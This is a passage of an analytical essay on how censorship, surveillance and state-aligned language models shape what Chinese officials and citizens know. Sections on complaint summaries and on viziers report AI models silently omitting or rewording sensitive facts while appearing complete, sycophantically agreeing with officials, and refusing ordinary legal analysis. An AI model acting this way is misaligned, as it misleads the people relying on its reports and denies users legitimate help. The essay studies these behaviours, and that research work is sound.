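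Households that consult a model separately don't learn of one another's grievances, even if the model is completely candid. This is just as true of American chatbots. Official alignment adds to the effect when the model declines to help with a joint petition, which would have shown households who else objected, or when it tells each household that residents broadly support the policy. Someone who would have spoken out might then stay silent, though she is as angry as before, because she expects fewer people to join her.

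People who learn something forbidden don't reliably pass it on. Chen and Yang tested this with students who shared dormitory rooms. A student who knew about a censored event from foreign news had only about a 12 per cent chance of passing that knowledge on to a given roommate. Some stories spread more readily, such as the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore wealth. Among students with no access of their own, 56 per cent could answer a question about the leak, compared with 78 per cent of those who had one roommate who had received both the subscription and the encouragement.

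Chen and Yang suggest several reasons for the low average. Uninformed students didn't know there was anything to ask about. Informed students risked more by spreading the news than by reading it, and tended to assume that everyone else had already heard it. Students without access made the opposite mistake and believed that classmates who used the tools knew no more about the news than those who didn't. A good number of people in one building can therefore know a fact while few of them realise how many others know it.

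Friction also divides the public into groups that know different things. New Books Network's *Margaret E. Roberts, "Censored"* summarises Roberts's argument that most people, who have little time for politics, don't get past the obstacles, while activists and journalists do. The two groups then find it hard to act together because they know different facts. Chatbots could widen this gap if most people rely on domestic models while activists and journalists use foreign ones.

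The Instagram block had the opposite effect, because it happened to millions of people on the same day and they all knew it. A refusal in a private chat reaches one person, who can't tell whether it was a fault, a reaction to her wording or a rule that applies to everyone. She can post a screenshot, but censors can delete it.

Chatbots don't stop neighbours from talking, either. A villager who has learned from one what the law entitles her to may be readier to raise the matter at the next gathering, and better able to explain it. So the effect on what people know about one another depends on whether they still ask one another or use chatbots instead. The usage figures don't show which, since 72 visits a month could replace 72 searches that nobody else would have seen, or a few questions that the whole village would have read. When questions do move from the group chat to the chatbot, the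 company that runs it can count them but the neighbours no longer can.

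## Surveillance and censorship systems trained on a public that censors itself

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in 2018 that artificial intelligence might turn the main handicap of twentieth-century autocracies, their wish to concentrate all information and power in one place, into a "decisive advantage". A government could record what people say and do, have software learn from those records what they want, and use the results to manipulate them.

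The political scientists Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) disagreed in *Spirals of Delusion*. Farrell later summarised their reply as saying that officials falsify data that affect their careers, and that software trained on false figures will repeat them. They added that learning systems can reinforce their own mistakes, and that this would be worse in countries where few people dare to point them out. Farrell concedes that these were "plausibility claims" rather than findings.

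An American example shows how such a loop works. Pluralistic's *The surprising truth about data-driven dictatorships* describes research by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, who gave PredPol, a crime prediction program, Oakland's drug arrest records from 2010. The program recommended sending police to a mainly Black, working-class neighbourhood, although a national survey indicated that people used drugs all over the city. When Lum and Isaac added simulated arrests from those patrols to the data, the program recommended the same neighbourhood more strongly. They could detect the error because they had an independent survey to compare with the program's recommendations. A government that has frightened people out of answering surveys honestly has less reliable data for checking its software.

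Harari's side also has a good argument, which Margaret Roberts makes in an interview with Rory Truex, in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* A government that uses machines to watch the public relies less on human agents whose interests differ from its own. If software read villagers' complaints and reported straight to the capital, a township head who wanted a promotion couldn't leave any out.

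How much this would help depends on whether the villagers complain. In the earlier example of a ruler trying to judge discontent in a county, four officials each passed on 70 per cent of complaints. Using software to bypass all four raises the mutual information from 0.07 bits to 0.46 if people speak freely. If they are frightened, it rises only from about 0.01 to 0.04, because the software can't read complaints that nobody has written.

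### A test with ten million posts

Repression makes people censor themselves, so the data a regime uses to train its AI systems reveal less about what people think. Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, calls this the *authoritarian data problem*. *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, his paper, tests how much the problem affects software that identifies posts for censorship.

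He began with 10 million Weibo posts from the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, which he could treat as fairly frank because platforms did not yet have to censor certain posts about the pandemic. He then obtained a model that a Chinese social media company uses to score posts for political sensitivity, and used it to score them all. He simulated repression by varying how far people hid or falsified their views, and measured how well AI trained on the remaining data could identify sensitive posts.

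The AI's accuracy fell as repression increased. It fell further in a simulated crisis, when people stopped censoring themselves and used language that was rare in its training data. Adding more posts from the same censored environment made almost no difference, but adding posts that Chinese speakers had written on Twitter, beyond the reach of Chinese censors, improved accuracy significantly. Even then, according to Pluralistic, the AI was far less accurate than when it had been trained on a full set of frank posts.

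More of the same data helps little when people hide their views. Suppose 30 per cent of people in a county are unhappy with its government, but only a fifth of them write what they think and the rest write as if they were content. Software that analyses 1,000 people's posts will estimate discontent at about 6 per cent, give or take 1.5 points. With a million people's posts, the estimate will still be about 6 per cent, but the margin will shrink to 0.05 points, making the wrong answer look more certain. To correct it, the government would need to know what share of unhappy people speak up. If a tenth of them did, an estimate of 6 per cent would mean that 60 per cent of people were unhappy. If half did, it would mean that 12 per cent were.

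The crisis result has a similar explanation. Suppose people express sensitive views by hinting or stating them openly. The software was trained on many hints and few open statements, so it catches 80 per cent of hints and 30 per cent of open statements. In ordinary times, 95 per cent of sensitive posts are hints, and the software catches about 78 per cent of all sensitive posts. In a crisis, people speak more plainly, so open statements rise to 70 per cent of sensitive posts and the software catches only 45 per cent of the total. Engineers who had tested it only on posts from before the crisis would not have seen this drop coming.

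Foreign posts help train these systems because they contain the plain statements that are missing at home. *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023) argues that data from democracies help AI built for repression, just as propaganda and censorship affect AI built in democracies. But the supply of foreign posts is limited, because more than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China (Yang, 2024, *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*). People also write differently abroad. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), the Hong Kong activist Nathan Law notes that the puns and coded phrases people use on Weibo may look nothing like posts on Twitter. He advises Chinese speakers on foreign platforms to write as plainly as possible, so that censors can't collect examples of the code there.

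### What the simulation leaves open

Yang's experiment is the best evidence in this dispute, but it tested only whether AI can identify posts a censor would want to remove, not how much a ruler knows. A ruler's knowledge also depends on whether officials learn about the public mood in other ways and whether anyone tells the leadership what the posts said.

Yang's experiment also used a company's scores as the correct answers, and these may differ from what the state wants. Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in *AI-tocracy*, examined an automated censorship system sold by a leading Chinese internet company and found a notable gap between its decisions and those of human censors. If the model Yang used has similar faults, some of the "errors" in his experiment may have involved posts that a human censor would have left alone.

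The self-censorship was also simulated, and real people decide what to hold back in more complicated ways. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *How We Express Ourselves Freely*, surveyed 526 Weibo users about how and why they censored themselves on different topics, and in posts, reposts and comments. Someone who won't post about a land dispute might still comment on a neighbour's post, which would give the software more to learn from than a simulation of posts alone would suggest. The pandemic posts, too, may be less frank than they look, because their writers had lived with censorship for years.

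Censorship and self-censorship also affect training data differently. When a platform deletes a post, the company can keep a copy as a labelled example, so more deletions give it more data to train on. A post that nobody dared to write leaves no copy. A country where people speak freely and censors delete heavily could therefore have excellent training data until people learned from the deletions what not to write.

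Companies evidently do have such examples. Apostol (2025), in *Advanced Chinese AI Censorship System Exposed by Dataset Leaked Online*, describes 133,000 flagged items in a leaked dataset for a censorship system built on a large language model. The system was meant to find content on subjects including corruption, labour disputes, military matters and political satire. The data problem may also affect such a model less than it affected the AI in Yang's experiment, because the model's pretraining text probably includes a lot of uncensored foreign writing, which would give it part of the advantage that Yang got by adding Twitter posts.

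But a model trained to avoid politics can be a poor tool for policing it. Roberts told Truex that DeepSeek sometimes declined to analyse Chinese legal documents for her, or got them wrong. Liu and colleagues found that Doubao often refused even to classify requests about organising people in China. A censorship office that sorted posts with the public version of Doubao would get refusals for many of the posts it most wanted to find. If the company noticed the problem, it could give the office a version without that training, at some expense.

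### Ten threats in a million people

A surveillance or censorship system gives each person or post a score, and even if its data is excellent, someone has to choose the score above which the police act. If the threshold is low, the system flags many innocent people, who resent it, and if it is high, the system misses people who do threaten the regime. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

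The problem is severe because real threats are rare. In one example, a system that is 99 per cent accurate scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also wrongly flag 1 per cent of the others, or about 10,000 people, so only about one in a thousand of the people it flags is a threat.

A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more of the ten. The first row below is the example from Anastasopoulos and Lian, and the other two use invented rates to show the trade-off.

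| Share of threats caught | Share of innocent people flagged | Threats caught | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people flagged per threat caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | about 10 | about 10,000 | about 1,000 |
| 70% | 0.1% | 7 | about 1,000 | about 143 |
| 40% | 0.01% | 4 | about 100 | about 25 |

Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. Any imperfect system does have to trade one kind of error against the other, but a better system can make far fewer of both. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, there would be about 1,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. The police could also run the 10,000 flagged people through a second test. If it were also 99 per cent accurate, only about 100 innocent people would remain flagged, along with nearly all of the ten threats. This works only if the two tests make different mistakes, which is less likely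 if they were trained on the same posts.

The dilemma is also weaker if rulers don't mind one of the errors. Jennifer Pan, who studied J. Prefecture's emails, argued in the interview with Truex that Chinese officials will accept a great many false positives, even to the point of mass internment, to avoid missing anyone. She added that most people may not object if surveillance seems to reduce street crime and never affects them personally. The zero-Covid restrictions were different because they disrupted daily life for a large part of the population.

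Those restrictions are Anastasopoulos and Lian's main case. China's health codes gave each person a green, yellow or red status, which could determine whether they were allowed to travel or leave home. People wrongly coded red often had no workable way to appeal. Public anger grew, protests spread to several cities in November 2022, and on 7 December the government abruptly dropped many of the rules. Anastasopoulos and Lian call such swings "threshold whiplash".

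The case fits the argument only partly. The protesters objected to the lockdowns as a whole, not just to errors in the codes, and the government was also under economic and administrative strain. In the most notorious misuse of the codes, local officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red in 2022 to stop them travelling to a protest about their money. That was the old problem of officials tampering with a system that their superiors rely on, not a statistical error.

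This kind of tampering affects what the ruler knows more than the false alarms do. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that local officials may suppress alerts when the leadership demands stability and inflate them when it demands vigilance. If a county's system flagged 10,000 people last year and 1,000 this year, a leader who sees only the totals can't tell whether the public calmed down or someone changed the setting from the first row of the table to the second. Law describes leaked documents showing that human analysts adjust the sensitivity of the internet surveillance systems that China exports, so a total is hard to interpret without a record of the settings.

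China keeps some records of this kind. Since March 2022, platforms whose recommendation systems can influence public opinion have had to file key details with the internet regulator and update them when the systems change. The central government can see the companies' settings in these filings, but not necessarily what a county police force does with its own software.

A government that boasts about its surveillance makes its own training data worse. People who believe that "the algorithm" sees everything will censor themselves even where no one is watching, so the government can get obedience from a system that barely works. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the panopticon bluff, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is looking. The bluff also increases preference falsification, and the government then trains its systems on the distorted data.

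### Where AI does help rulers

Facial recognition largely avoids the data problem, because people can't easily censor their faces. In a different paper also called *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) compared records of unrest across China with government purchases of the technology. They found that local unrest led governments to buy more of it, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. The data covered 9,267 instances of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly 3 million procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*.

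This is strong evidence that AI can help a regime keep control. It doesn't contradict Yang, because recognising a face is a different task from recognising an opinion. Anastasopoulos and Lian make much the same distinction between confirming the identity of someone the state already suspects, which AI does well, and finding unknown opponents among millions of people, which it does much less reliably.

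Police can use cameras to identify who came to a protest, but not why they came. If the cameras then discourage people from coming, officials lose protests as a source of information. Protests are a late and disruptive sign of discontent, but a county government can't easily hide them. So the purchases that Beraja and colleagues studied may have made local governments safer and national leaders less well informed, although the study didn't measure what anyone knew.

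Governments also hold records that citizens don't write. MindBlog's *Why does AI hinder democratization?* (2025) reproduces the abstract of a study by Chu and colleagues, who found that advances in AI and communications technology had hindered democracy in many countries over the previous decade. They argue that rulers gain more than civil society groups because rulers have better access to administrative data. Tax payments, land registers and hospital visits can reveal hardship even if everyone is afraid to mention it. An AI system that compared the land register with bank transfers could find the villager's missing compensation without reading any complaints. It would fail if the county had falsified the register, so the objection that Farrell and colleagues raised still applies.

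Commercial censorship systems are useful to the state in a similar way. Cao and colleagues conclude that the main strength of the system they studied is profiling users and sorting information on a large scale, rather than copying human censors' decisions. It can show which users keep returning to a subject even if it is mediocre at judging individual posts. *The party's AI* (2025), a report from the Australian research institute ASPI, finds that the party has created markets to encourage companies to develop such tools.

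Software that finds and deletes posts about corruption and labour disputes could also count them for officials. But a platform's censorship team only needs to remove the posts, and has no reason to tell a ministry that complaints about unpaid wages have doubled in one city. A government could require platforms to report these counts. The counts would still leave out whatever people had chosen not to post, and they would leave out more in the kind of crisis that Yang simulated.

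### What people type in private

Chatbots might supply some of what people leave out of their posts. A villager who wouldn't write on Weibo that the county cheated her may well ask a chatbot what to do about it, and may include the amount, the date and the official's name. Her neighbours don't see the question, and she is asking for her own benefit, like the letter writers whose complaints Dimitrov found informative.

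Doubao's operator could have a very large record of users' disputes with officials. At the usage rates reported for 2026, people open Doubao about 27.5 billion times a month. If one visit in 10,000 concerned such a dispute, there would be about 2.75 million of these visits, roughly twice the number of calls to Beijing's complaint hotline. The proportion is a guess, but even a much smaller one would produce a substantial record.

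That record would also bypass the county, because the company stores it and a township head can't remove the awkward parts. Weibo had the same advantage over the propaganda department in J. Prefecture. An assistant that the county runs itself doesn't have this advantage, because the 2025 Guidelines leave each department to manage its own logs.

Chinese law gives the state access to these conversations but doesn't require companies to hand them over regularly, except that they must report illegal use. Article 11 of the Interim Measures forbids companies to keep identifiable records of what users type, or to give users' records to others, unless the law permits it. Article 19 requires companies to cooperate with inspections and give regulators the technical help and data they need. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, companies must provide data when police and state security agencies demand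 it to protect national security or investigate crimes. The agencies must first go through what the law calls strict approval procedures.

These powers are better suited to investigating individuals than to studying public opinion. An agency that suspects someone of planning a protest can probably get her conversations. An official who wants to know why farmers in one province are unhappy has no obvious legal provision to cite, though few companies would refuse a ministry that interpreted "national security" broadly. A company could publish or supply totals without names, which would raise fewer legal difficulties and might be more useful to a ruler.

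Questions are harder to interpret than complaints. Someone who asks how land compensation works may have been cheated, or may be a student or an official checking the rules. With a candid model, the person would usually explain her situation to get better advice, and the logs would make clear why she was asking. A model that sends her to official channels after the first message ends the conversation before she gives details such as the name of her village, so restricting the model's answers also reduces the information in its logs.

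The logs are informative only while people feel safe, and people quickly find out when they aren't safe. In September 2025, after microphones caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing how long humans might live, a WeChat user sent a colleague a private joke about immortality. Law recounts that the message vanished from the sender's phone and never reached the colleague. Another user then tested the phrase and confirmed that WeChat was blocking it, which showed that software was scanning private messages.

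Suppose 1 per cent of a chatbot's users in any county ask about land disputes out of curiosity or for work, and in an angry county another 4 per cent ask because they have a grievance. With 1,000 users in each county, that makes about 50 questions in the angry county and 10 in a calm one, which is a clear difference. Then the police question a villager about something she typed, and the story spreads. If 95 per cent of the people with grievances stop asking, the angry county's total falls to about 12, and chance could easily account for the extra two. With 100,000 users in each county, the totals would be about 1,200 and 1,000. That gap is too large to be chance, but it could still come from ordinary differences between the counties, such as one having more law students.

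The state depends on people's willingness to take part here, as it does on other platforms. *The Digital Dilemma* (2025), a study of social media and the social credit system in China, argues that voluntary participation matters to the state, which needs feedback on its policies, and to companies, which need users. Chatbot users can stop sharing their complaints with a chatbot but keep asking it about everything else, like the graduate student who takes hers to ChatGPT, so the company's usage figures would hardly change.

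How long people keep confiding in chatbots therefore depends on how officials use the conversations they read. If investigators in the capital used them to find the missing money and left the villagers alone, the village might never learn how the investigators knew. But the villagers would probably find out within days if the investigators forwarded the conversations to the county police.

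## What officials learn when such models report to them

Officials also learn from people's open complaints, and since early 2025 Chinese offices have used language models to handle some of them. A model that sorts or summarises these complaints can change what officials know even if the person complaining has never used a chatbot.

### What officials use models for

Local governments in China announced uses for DeepSeek's R1 model within weeks of its release in January 2025. The party chief of Zhengzhou, a provincial capital, told senior officials to use such models "to support decision-making, analysis and problem-solving", according to The Star's *Local officials in China told to use DeepSeek AI* (2025). Most early uses were simpler than that. Thome describes a chatbot that answers routine questions in Guiyang and an "AI civil servant" in Beijing that helps businesses register and fill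 in forms. Sixth Tone's *As DeepSeek Expands, China's Cities Roll Out 'AI Public Servants'* reports similar services from Hohhot to Guangzhou.

Complaint hotlines adopted DeepSeek early. Liaoning province added it to its 12345 line to analyse what callers say and suggest answers. *Chinese localities adopt DeepSeek as application of AI accelerates in China* (2025), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that this should make organising the data 20 times faster than by hand. Police forces followed, and ASPI found that many local bureaus announced uses in risk prediction, dispatch and data analysis during 2025. These announcements don't show how much staff rely on the model once it is installed.

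In March 2025 the Xiamen City Data Administration (2025) published a list of 110 AI applications that city and district departments wanted companies to build. The police wanted software to transcribe emergency calls, pick out the main facts and fill in the form. The industry bureau wanted a model to analyse the local economy and warn of trouble.

The Cyberspace Administration of China's Guidelines of October 2025 made many such uses national policy. They suggest that departments use models to rank incoming calls and documents by priority, route them to the right office, draft documents, and analyse public feedback to judge whether a policy is working. They also stress that models should only support staff. But if a model ranks a thousand complaints and an official has time to read only the top fifty, the ranking largely determines what he knows.

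Companies also sell software for reporting on online opinion. ASPI describes Eefung, a Changsha firm that sells monitoring tools to governments and businesses. Eefung says one of its products makes analysts more than ten times as efficient at writing public-opinion reports. The state is paying for its own tools for some minority languages, because DeepSeek and most other commercial models handle those languages poorly. A laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing is developing models to find keywords in and summarize posts in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean. Its stated aim is to protect stability, but officials could also learn things from the summaries that they could not have read for themselves.

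There is much less public evidence about foreign-policy and military analysis. GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) mentions a surveillance operation that claimed to send Chinese security services real-time reports on protests in the West. Its operators used OpenAI's tools to fix code and write sales material, so the case doesn't show a model analysing anything for the state. In March 2025, Thome found no evidence that the Chinese military used DeepSeek, but thought it highly likely that the military would. When CEIAS asked about Australia, it got Beijing's position instead. Nobody outside the government knows whether such answers reach foreign-policy briefings.

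### One complaint on its way up

Suppose a villager calls the hotline and says that Zhao, the deputy head of her county, kept 1.2 million yuan of land compensation owed to 23 households. Her complaint has to get through intake, classification, summary and briefing before a provincial leader hears of it.

At intake, software turns the call into a form. If the form has no space for the name of an accused official, the name may be lost even though nobody censored it. An assistant that treats accusations against officials as sensitive might explain the compensation law and end the conversation. But a human operator who knows Zhao can do worse, by leaving out his name or warning him. Software that keeps a transcript of every call makes both harder to hide, especially if someone else checks the transcripts. Xiamen's civil affairs bureau proposed a similar check, using a model to review the call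 records of its own service staff.

The model must next classify the complaint, and a leaked dataset from a Chinese censorship system suggests that models can recognise accusations like the villager's. TechCrunch's *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* lists examples from the dataset, including a complaint about rural poverty, a report about a corrupt party member, and a plea for help from people whom corrupt police were shaking down. The system sorts content into 38 categories, and nobody knows who built it, according to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025). An office can use a label like "corrupt police" to send a complaint to a censor for deletion or to an inspector for investigation, so the loss of information depends on how the office uses the label.

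The label also determines which office handles the complaint. If the model files the villager's call under "land compensation", the hotline will probably send it to the county government, where Zhao works. Soon Kueh connects today's complaint platforms to the "Fengqiao experience", a 1960s slogan that Xi Jinping has revived, which calls for settling disputes locally rather than passing them to higher authorities. A model that followed this principle would send the villager's complaint to the accused. This would not result from its training in official values, since an uncensored American model with the same instructions would do the same.

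If the province instead told the model to send every complaint that names an official to the level above that official, Zhao's staff could not quietly make an exception for him. Some surveillance systems already seem to work this way. ASPI found a 2023 tender from Zhangjiang, a town in Shanghai, for software that detects gathering crowds on camera and raises an alarm, which the town's system can pass up to the district. If the software works as the tender describes, a town leader who wanted to hide a protest outside his office would have trouble stopping that alarm.

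No published study appears to have tested how state-aligned models summarise citizens' complaints. The closest experiments asked models to describe or repeat other material. Yang and colleagues showed Chinese models images of subjects such as the 2022 protest on Beijing's Sitong Bridge, with a neutral instruction to describe them. Some answers openly endorsed the government's position, some replaced the facts with euphemisms, and some avoided the subject. Dai and colleagues asked models to repeat Wikipedia pages and sometimes got a shortened "neutral" version, or a text that replaced the original with the Chinese government's preferred position. Some replies left material out but looked complete. American models did some of this too, and GPT-5 was the most likely to return a page with the awkward parts removed.

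An official might not notice such changes. The audit *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* tested DeepSeek on 646 sensitive topics, and only 12 produced an error or an empty reply. The gap between the model's reasoning and its answers was widest for prompts that mentioned the Chinese government or encouraged collective action. It was also wider for social rights and environmental protests than for science or history. The villager's complaint involves a government and a shared grievance, so it resembles the subjects on which DeepSeek omitted most. But she is complaining about one county official rather than national policy, which a model might treat as routine.

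A softened summary of her call could read "Some residents raised concerns about the progress of compensation payments." This is true, but it omits the name, the sum and the number of households. However, the propaganda department in J. Prefecture was much more likely to pass positively worded complaints up to its superiors than negatively worded ones. If a model removed the villager's insults but kept her facts, her complaint might reach higher officials than it would have in her own words.

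Summaries omit rare items even when nobody has a political motive. Suppose a hotline receives 1,000 complaints. Of these, 700 concern noise, parking and heating, and 6 accuse named officials of theft. A summary of the five most common subjects will omit those six, whichever model writes it. To find out how much official values add to this loss, one would have to give the same complaints to a model that isn't required to express those values.

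Sharing one model across counties, as the Guidelines recommend, also changes the pattern of errors. Suppose ten similar counties each receive 100 complaints about land, and their clerks pass on anything from 20 to 90. A prefecture official might wonder why neighbouring counties differ so much. If a shared model drops 60 complaints in every county, he sees 40 from each and has no differences to question. But he can still compare the counties accurately, and he could correct all ten totals if he learned what share the model drops.

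The last step is the briefing, which a person usually writes with a model's help. At least one Chinese official or contractor seems to have worked this way. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had ChatGPT edit periodic status reports on covert online operations. A county official could likewise use a model to make a thin report look thorough. He could leave Zhao out of his request for two pages on progress in land management, and the model would have no way to detect the omission.

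Models can also make it harder for officials to protect one another. Prosecutors in Shanghai use a system, trained on more than 200,000 legal documents, that recommends whether to prosecute. ASPI reports that a prosecutor who wants to drop a case when the system recommends prosecution has to explain why and submit a form for approval. If Zhao's case had reached such a system, a friendly prosecutor could still have dropped it, but would have left a record. The rule applies only after somebody has opened a case. It also puts pressure on prosecutors who want to spare an innocent person, and Chinese courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024.

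| Step | Observed | Inferred | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Hotlines and government chatbots use DeepSeek | Restricted models cut some accusations short | How often this happens on a real hotline |
| Classification | A leaked system flags complaints about corrupt police | Local routing sends some accusations to the accused | Whether training in official values changes how models sort complaints |
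| Summary | Chinese models omit or reword sensitive facts in other tasks | They do the same to complaints | Any complaint summary by a state-aligned model |
| Briefing | A user linked to the police had a model edit internal reports | Model-written reports are blander | Whether their readers know less |
| Getting past an official | Shanghai's system makes prosecutors justify dropping cases | Officials find it harder to bury accusations | Whether more accusations reach superiors |

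At each of these steps, a model could serve the province better than the clerk it replaces. But the provincial leaders above J. Prefecture didn't look for complaints they could have found with a web search. If they still don't want to know, a complete record of the villager's call will change nothing.

### Dictators and their viziers

Human advisers distort reports because they want things for themselves. *Dictators and Their Viziers*, by the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, argues that dictators often surround themselves with mediocre people because competent advisers are better at recognising threats to the ruler, and so also better at recognising when they would gain by joining one. In a 2013 Moscow Times article, *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent*, one of the two calls this a "toy model", good for illustrating how things work but not for precise forecasts.

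Suppose, for example, that the ruler's enemy is strong with probability 0.3 and weak otherwise. An adviser who joins a strong enemy gains 10, one who joins a weak enemy loses 20, and one who stays loyal gets nothing. An adviser who can't tell whether the enemy is strong expects to lose 11 by changing sides, so he stays loyal. One who can always tell will betray the ruler whenever the enemy is strong.

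Most advisers are somewhere in between. If an adviser's judgement is right with probability *a*, and he judges the enemy to be strong, the chance that it really is strong is

0.3*a* / (0.3*a* + 0.7(1 − *a*)).

The adviser gains from betrayal once that chance exceeds two thirds, which requires *a* to be above about 0.82. A ruler who fears betrayal above all therefore wants an adviser who is wrong at least about 18 per cent of the time. If the ruler grows weaker, so that the enemy is strong half the time, the limit falls to 0.67, which means that rulers in more danger have reason to choose less accurate advisers.

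In *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, Zakharov (2016) also lets the subordinate choose how loyal to be, and considers what the subordinate could do if the ruler fell. Gehlbach, Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja are working on a version in which the ruler's right-hand man can try to replace him in a coup.

None of this applies directly to a language model. It doesn't want the throne, has no career to protect under the next ruler, and can't expect a reward from an enemy. A ruler could use the most accurate model available without fearing betrayal, which he can't do with a gifted minister. He could also ask it the same question a hundred times, or ask a copy that has never heard his opinion. By this reasoning, rulers who use models should not have to choose between loyalty and competence.

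Language models don't completely free rulers from choosing between loyalty to official values and accuracy, because the same choice arises when developers train the model. A state that rewards models for expressing official values gives up some accuracy on the subjects those values cover. An incompetent minister is likely to be bad at most things, while a state-aligned model can be excellent at forecasting floods and still unreliable on land disputes. That may be more dangerous, because a leader who has seen the model forecast floods correctly has reason to trust it on land disputes too.

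A model can also tell officials what they want to hear without having any motive to do so. ASPI notes that AI systems tend towards sycophancy, or agreeing with their users, and that a system for reviewing evidence might therefore overlook facts that favour the defence. If a governor asks a model to confirm that his resettlement policy is popular, it may say yes, as a frightened adviser would. He could avoid this by asking a neutral question, though that works less well with a frightened adviser.

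People with their own ambitions control the model. Someone writes its standing instructions, chooses the documents it consults and decides which complaints it receives. Whoever does this for a leader can influence what the leader learns, much as a vizier could, and the leader may not know who that person is.

### Asking a model what the public thinks

Officials who distrust their subordinates might also be tempted to consult a model instead of the public. Researchers have tested whether a model can replace survey respondents by giving it a description of a person, such as a poor man of 45 without a degree, and asking how he would answer. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is DeepSeek a New Voice Among LLMs in Public Opinion Simulation?*, did this for 2,000 people from a large online survey in China and compared the models' answers with the real ones.

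One question was whether a rich person deserves better medical services, with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

| Model | Low income | Medium income | High income |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14% | 54% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Llama 3.3 | 11% | 57% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 | 55% | 57% | 42% |

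Three of the four models did worse than random guessing for people on low incomes, who made up 44 per cent of the sample. Two of those three were American, so official values can't be the main explanation. The fourth, Qwen, scored much higher, at 55 per cent, because it gave the same answer for 99.9 per cent of low-income people and about 55 per cent of them had given that answer. An official who relied on it would conclude that poorer people were almost unanimous, when nearly half of them had answered differently.

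DeepSeek-R1, which many local governments installed, was hardly usable for this. On average, 57 per cent of its replies were invalid, and in the worst case 99.6 per cent were. Qi and colleagues attribute the invalid replies partly to the model reasoning for so long that it ran out of space before answering, and partly to possible censorship of questions about China. Asking in Chinese didn't reliably make any of the models more accurate.

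The models were not good at simulating Americans either. On a question about abortion with three possible answers, DeepSeek-V3 was right 53 per cent of the time and the others at most 46 per cent. These figures aren't directly comparable with the Chinese ones, because the descriptions of Americans also included their party and ideology. In Europe, *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) found that simulated respondents mostly reflect what a model assumes about a whole country.

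Even a model that reproduced every survey answer perfectly would miss any views that respondents in an authoritarian country had hidden. Its answers also couldn't reflect a land deal made after its training. The Guidelines suggest analysing real public feedback and don't mention simulated respondents, so there is little sign yet that Chinese officials want to use simulated respondents instead.

### A franker model for insiders

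A state could try to keep the benefits of censorship and avoid the drawbacks by giving its own officials a less restricted model. China has long done something similar with news by circulating restricted bulletins to officials. The Guidelines leave some room for such a model. Their rule about filed models covers general tasks such as drafting, but for specialised work such as law enforcement, departments may train their own models with expert knowledge and specialised data. A model trained on case files could discuss corruption in more detail than a public chatbot does.

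Under other parts of the Guidelines, however, departments should follow the rules for public services and have news media help review and approve the training data for government models. Since the party controls China's news media, this would bring those models closer to the official account.

The best-documented model for insiders also keeps very close to the official line. The Decoder's *China tests "Xi Jinping LLM" as a politically aligned language model* relays a report that a research institute under the internet regulator had built a model on Xi Jinping's political thought and other approved material about cyberspace. The model answers questions, writes reports and translates, and the institute was testing it internally. The institute's staff could already read Xi's speeches, so they presumably gained speed and safe wording. A superior would learn very little from the model's reports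 about what people outside the institute think.

Some offices may have a less restricted model by accident. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed markedly from those of other, mostly Western, models, but answers from a copy hosted on Amazon's cloud service did not. A Chinese city that runs its own copy might therefore escape some restrictions. But other researchers found restrictions in downloaded copies of R1, Amazon may have configured its version differently, and a Chinese office has to add its own filters. Nobody has published a test of a copy inside a Chinese government office.

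Censors' tools must be able to process forbidden content, as the leaked system was meant to do. But a system can label such content without writing candid briefings about it, and its makers may have meant only censors to see the results.

Some people working for the Chinese state use American models, although OpenAI doesn't allow access from China. The user who had ChatGPT edit status reports also asked it to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but it refused. OpenAI's lead investigator calls such operations large and sustained in Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). Another OpenAI report describes a user, probably connected to a government body, who wanted help proposing a system to warn of the arrival of Uyghurs whom the authorities considered high-risk. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes people, probably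 working for a contractor of provincial-level governments, who used VPNs to disguise their location and get ChatGPT to write propaganda.

Insiders can reach less restricted models, but in the known cases they used them to write and plan rather than to find out what citizens think. These cases are a skewed sample because they come from OpenAI's reports on accounts it banned. An official who asked ChatGPT why farmers in his province were angry would have broken the rules on access, but would be unlikely to appear in a report on malicious use.

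Suppose a candid model warns an official that trouble is coming in a county, and he must decide whether to pass on the warning. If he does and it proves right, he gains 1. If it proves wrong, he has spread a rumour and loses 10. If he says nothing and trouble comes, he loses 2, because others share the blame. He should then pass on the warning if the model is right more than about 77 per cent of the time, so a more accurate model would lead him to report more.

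Now suppose the county belongs to a friend of his superior, who punishes true warnings too, though less severely than false ones. If the official loses 3 for a correct warning instead of gaining 1, he is better off staying silent even if the model is never wrong. Improving the model can't solve this, because the official already believes it.

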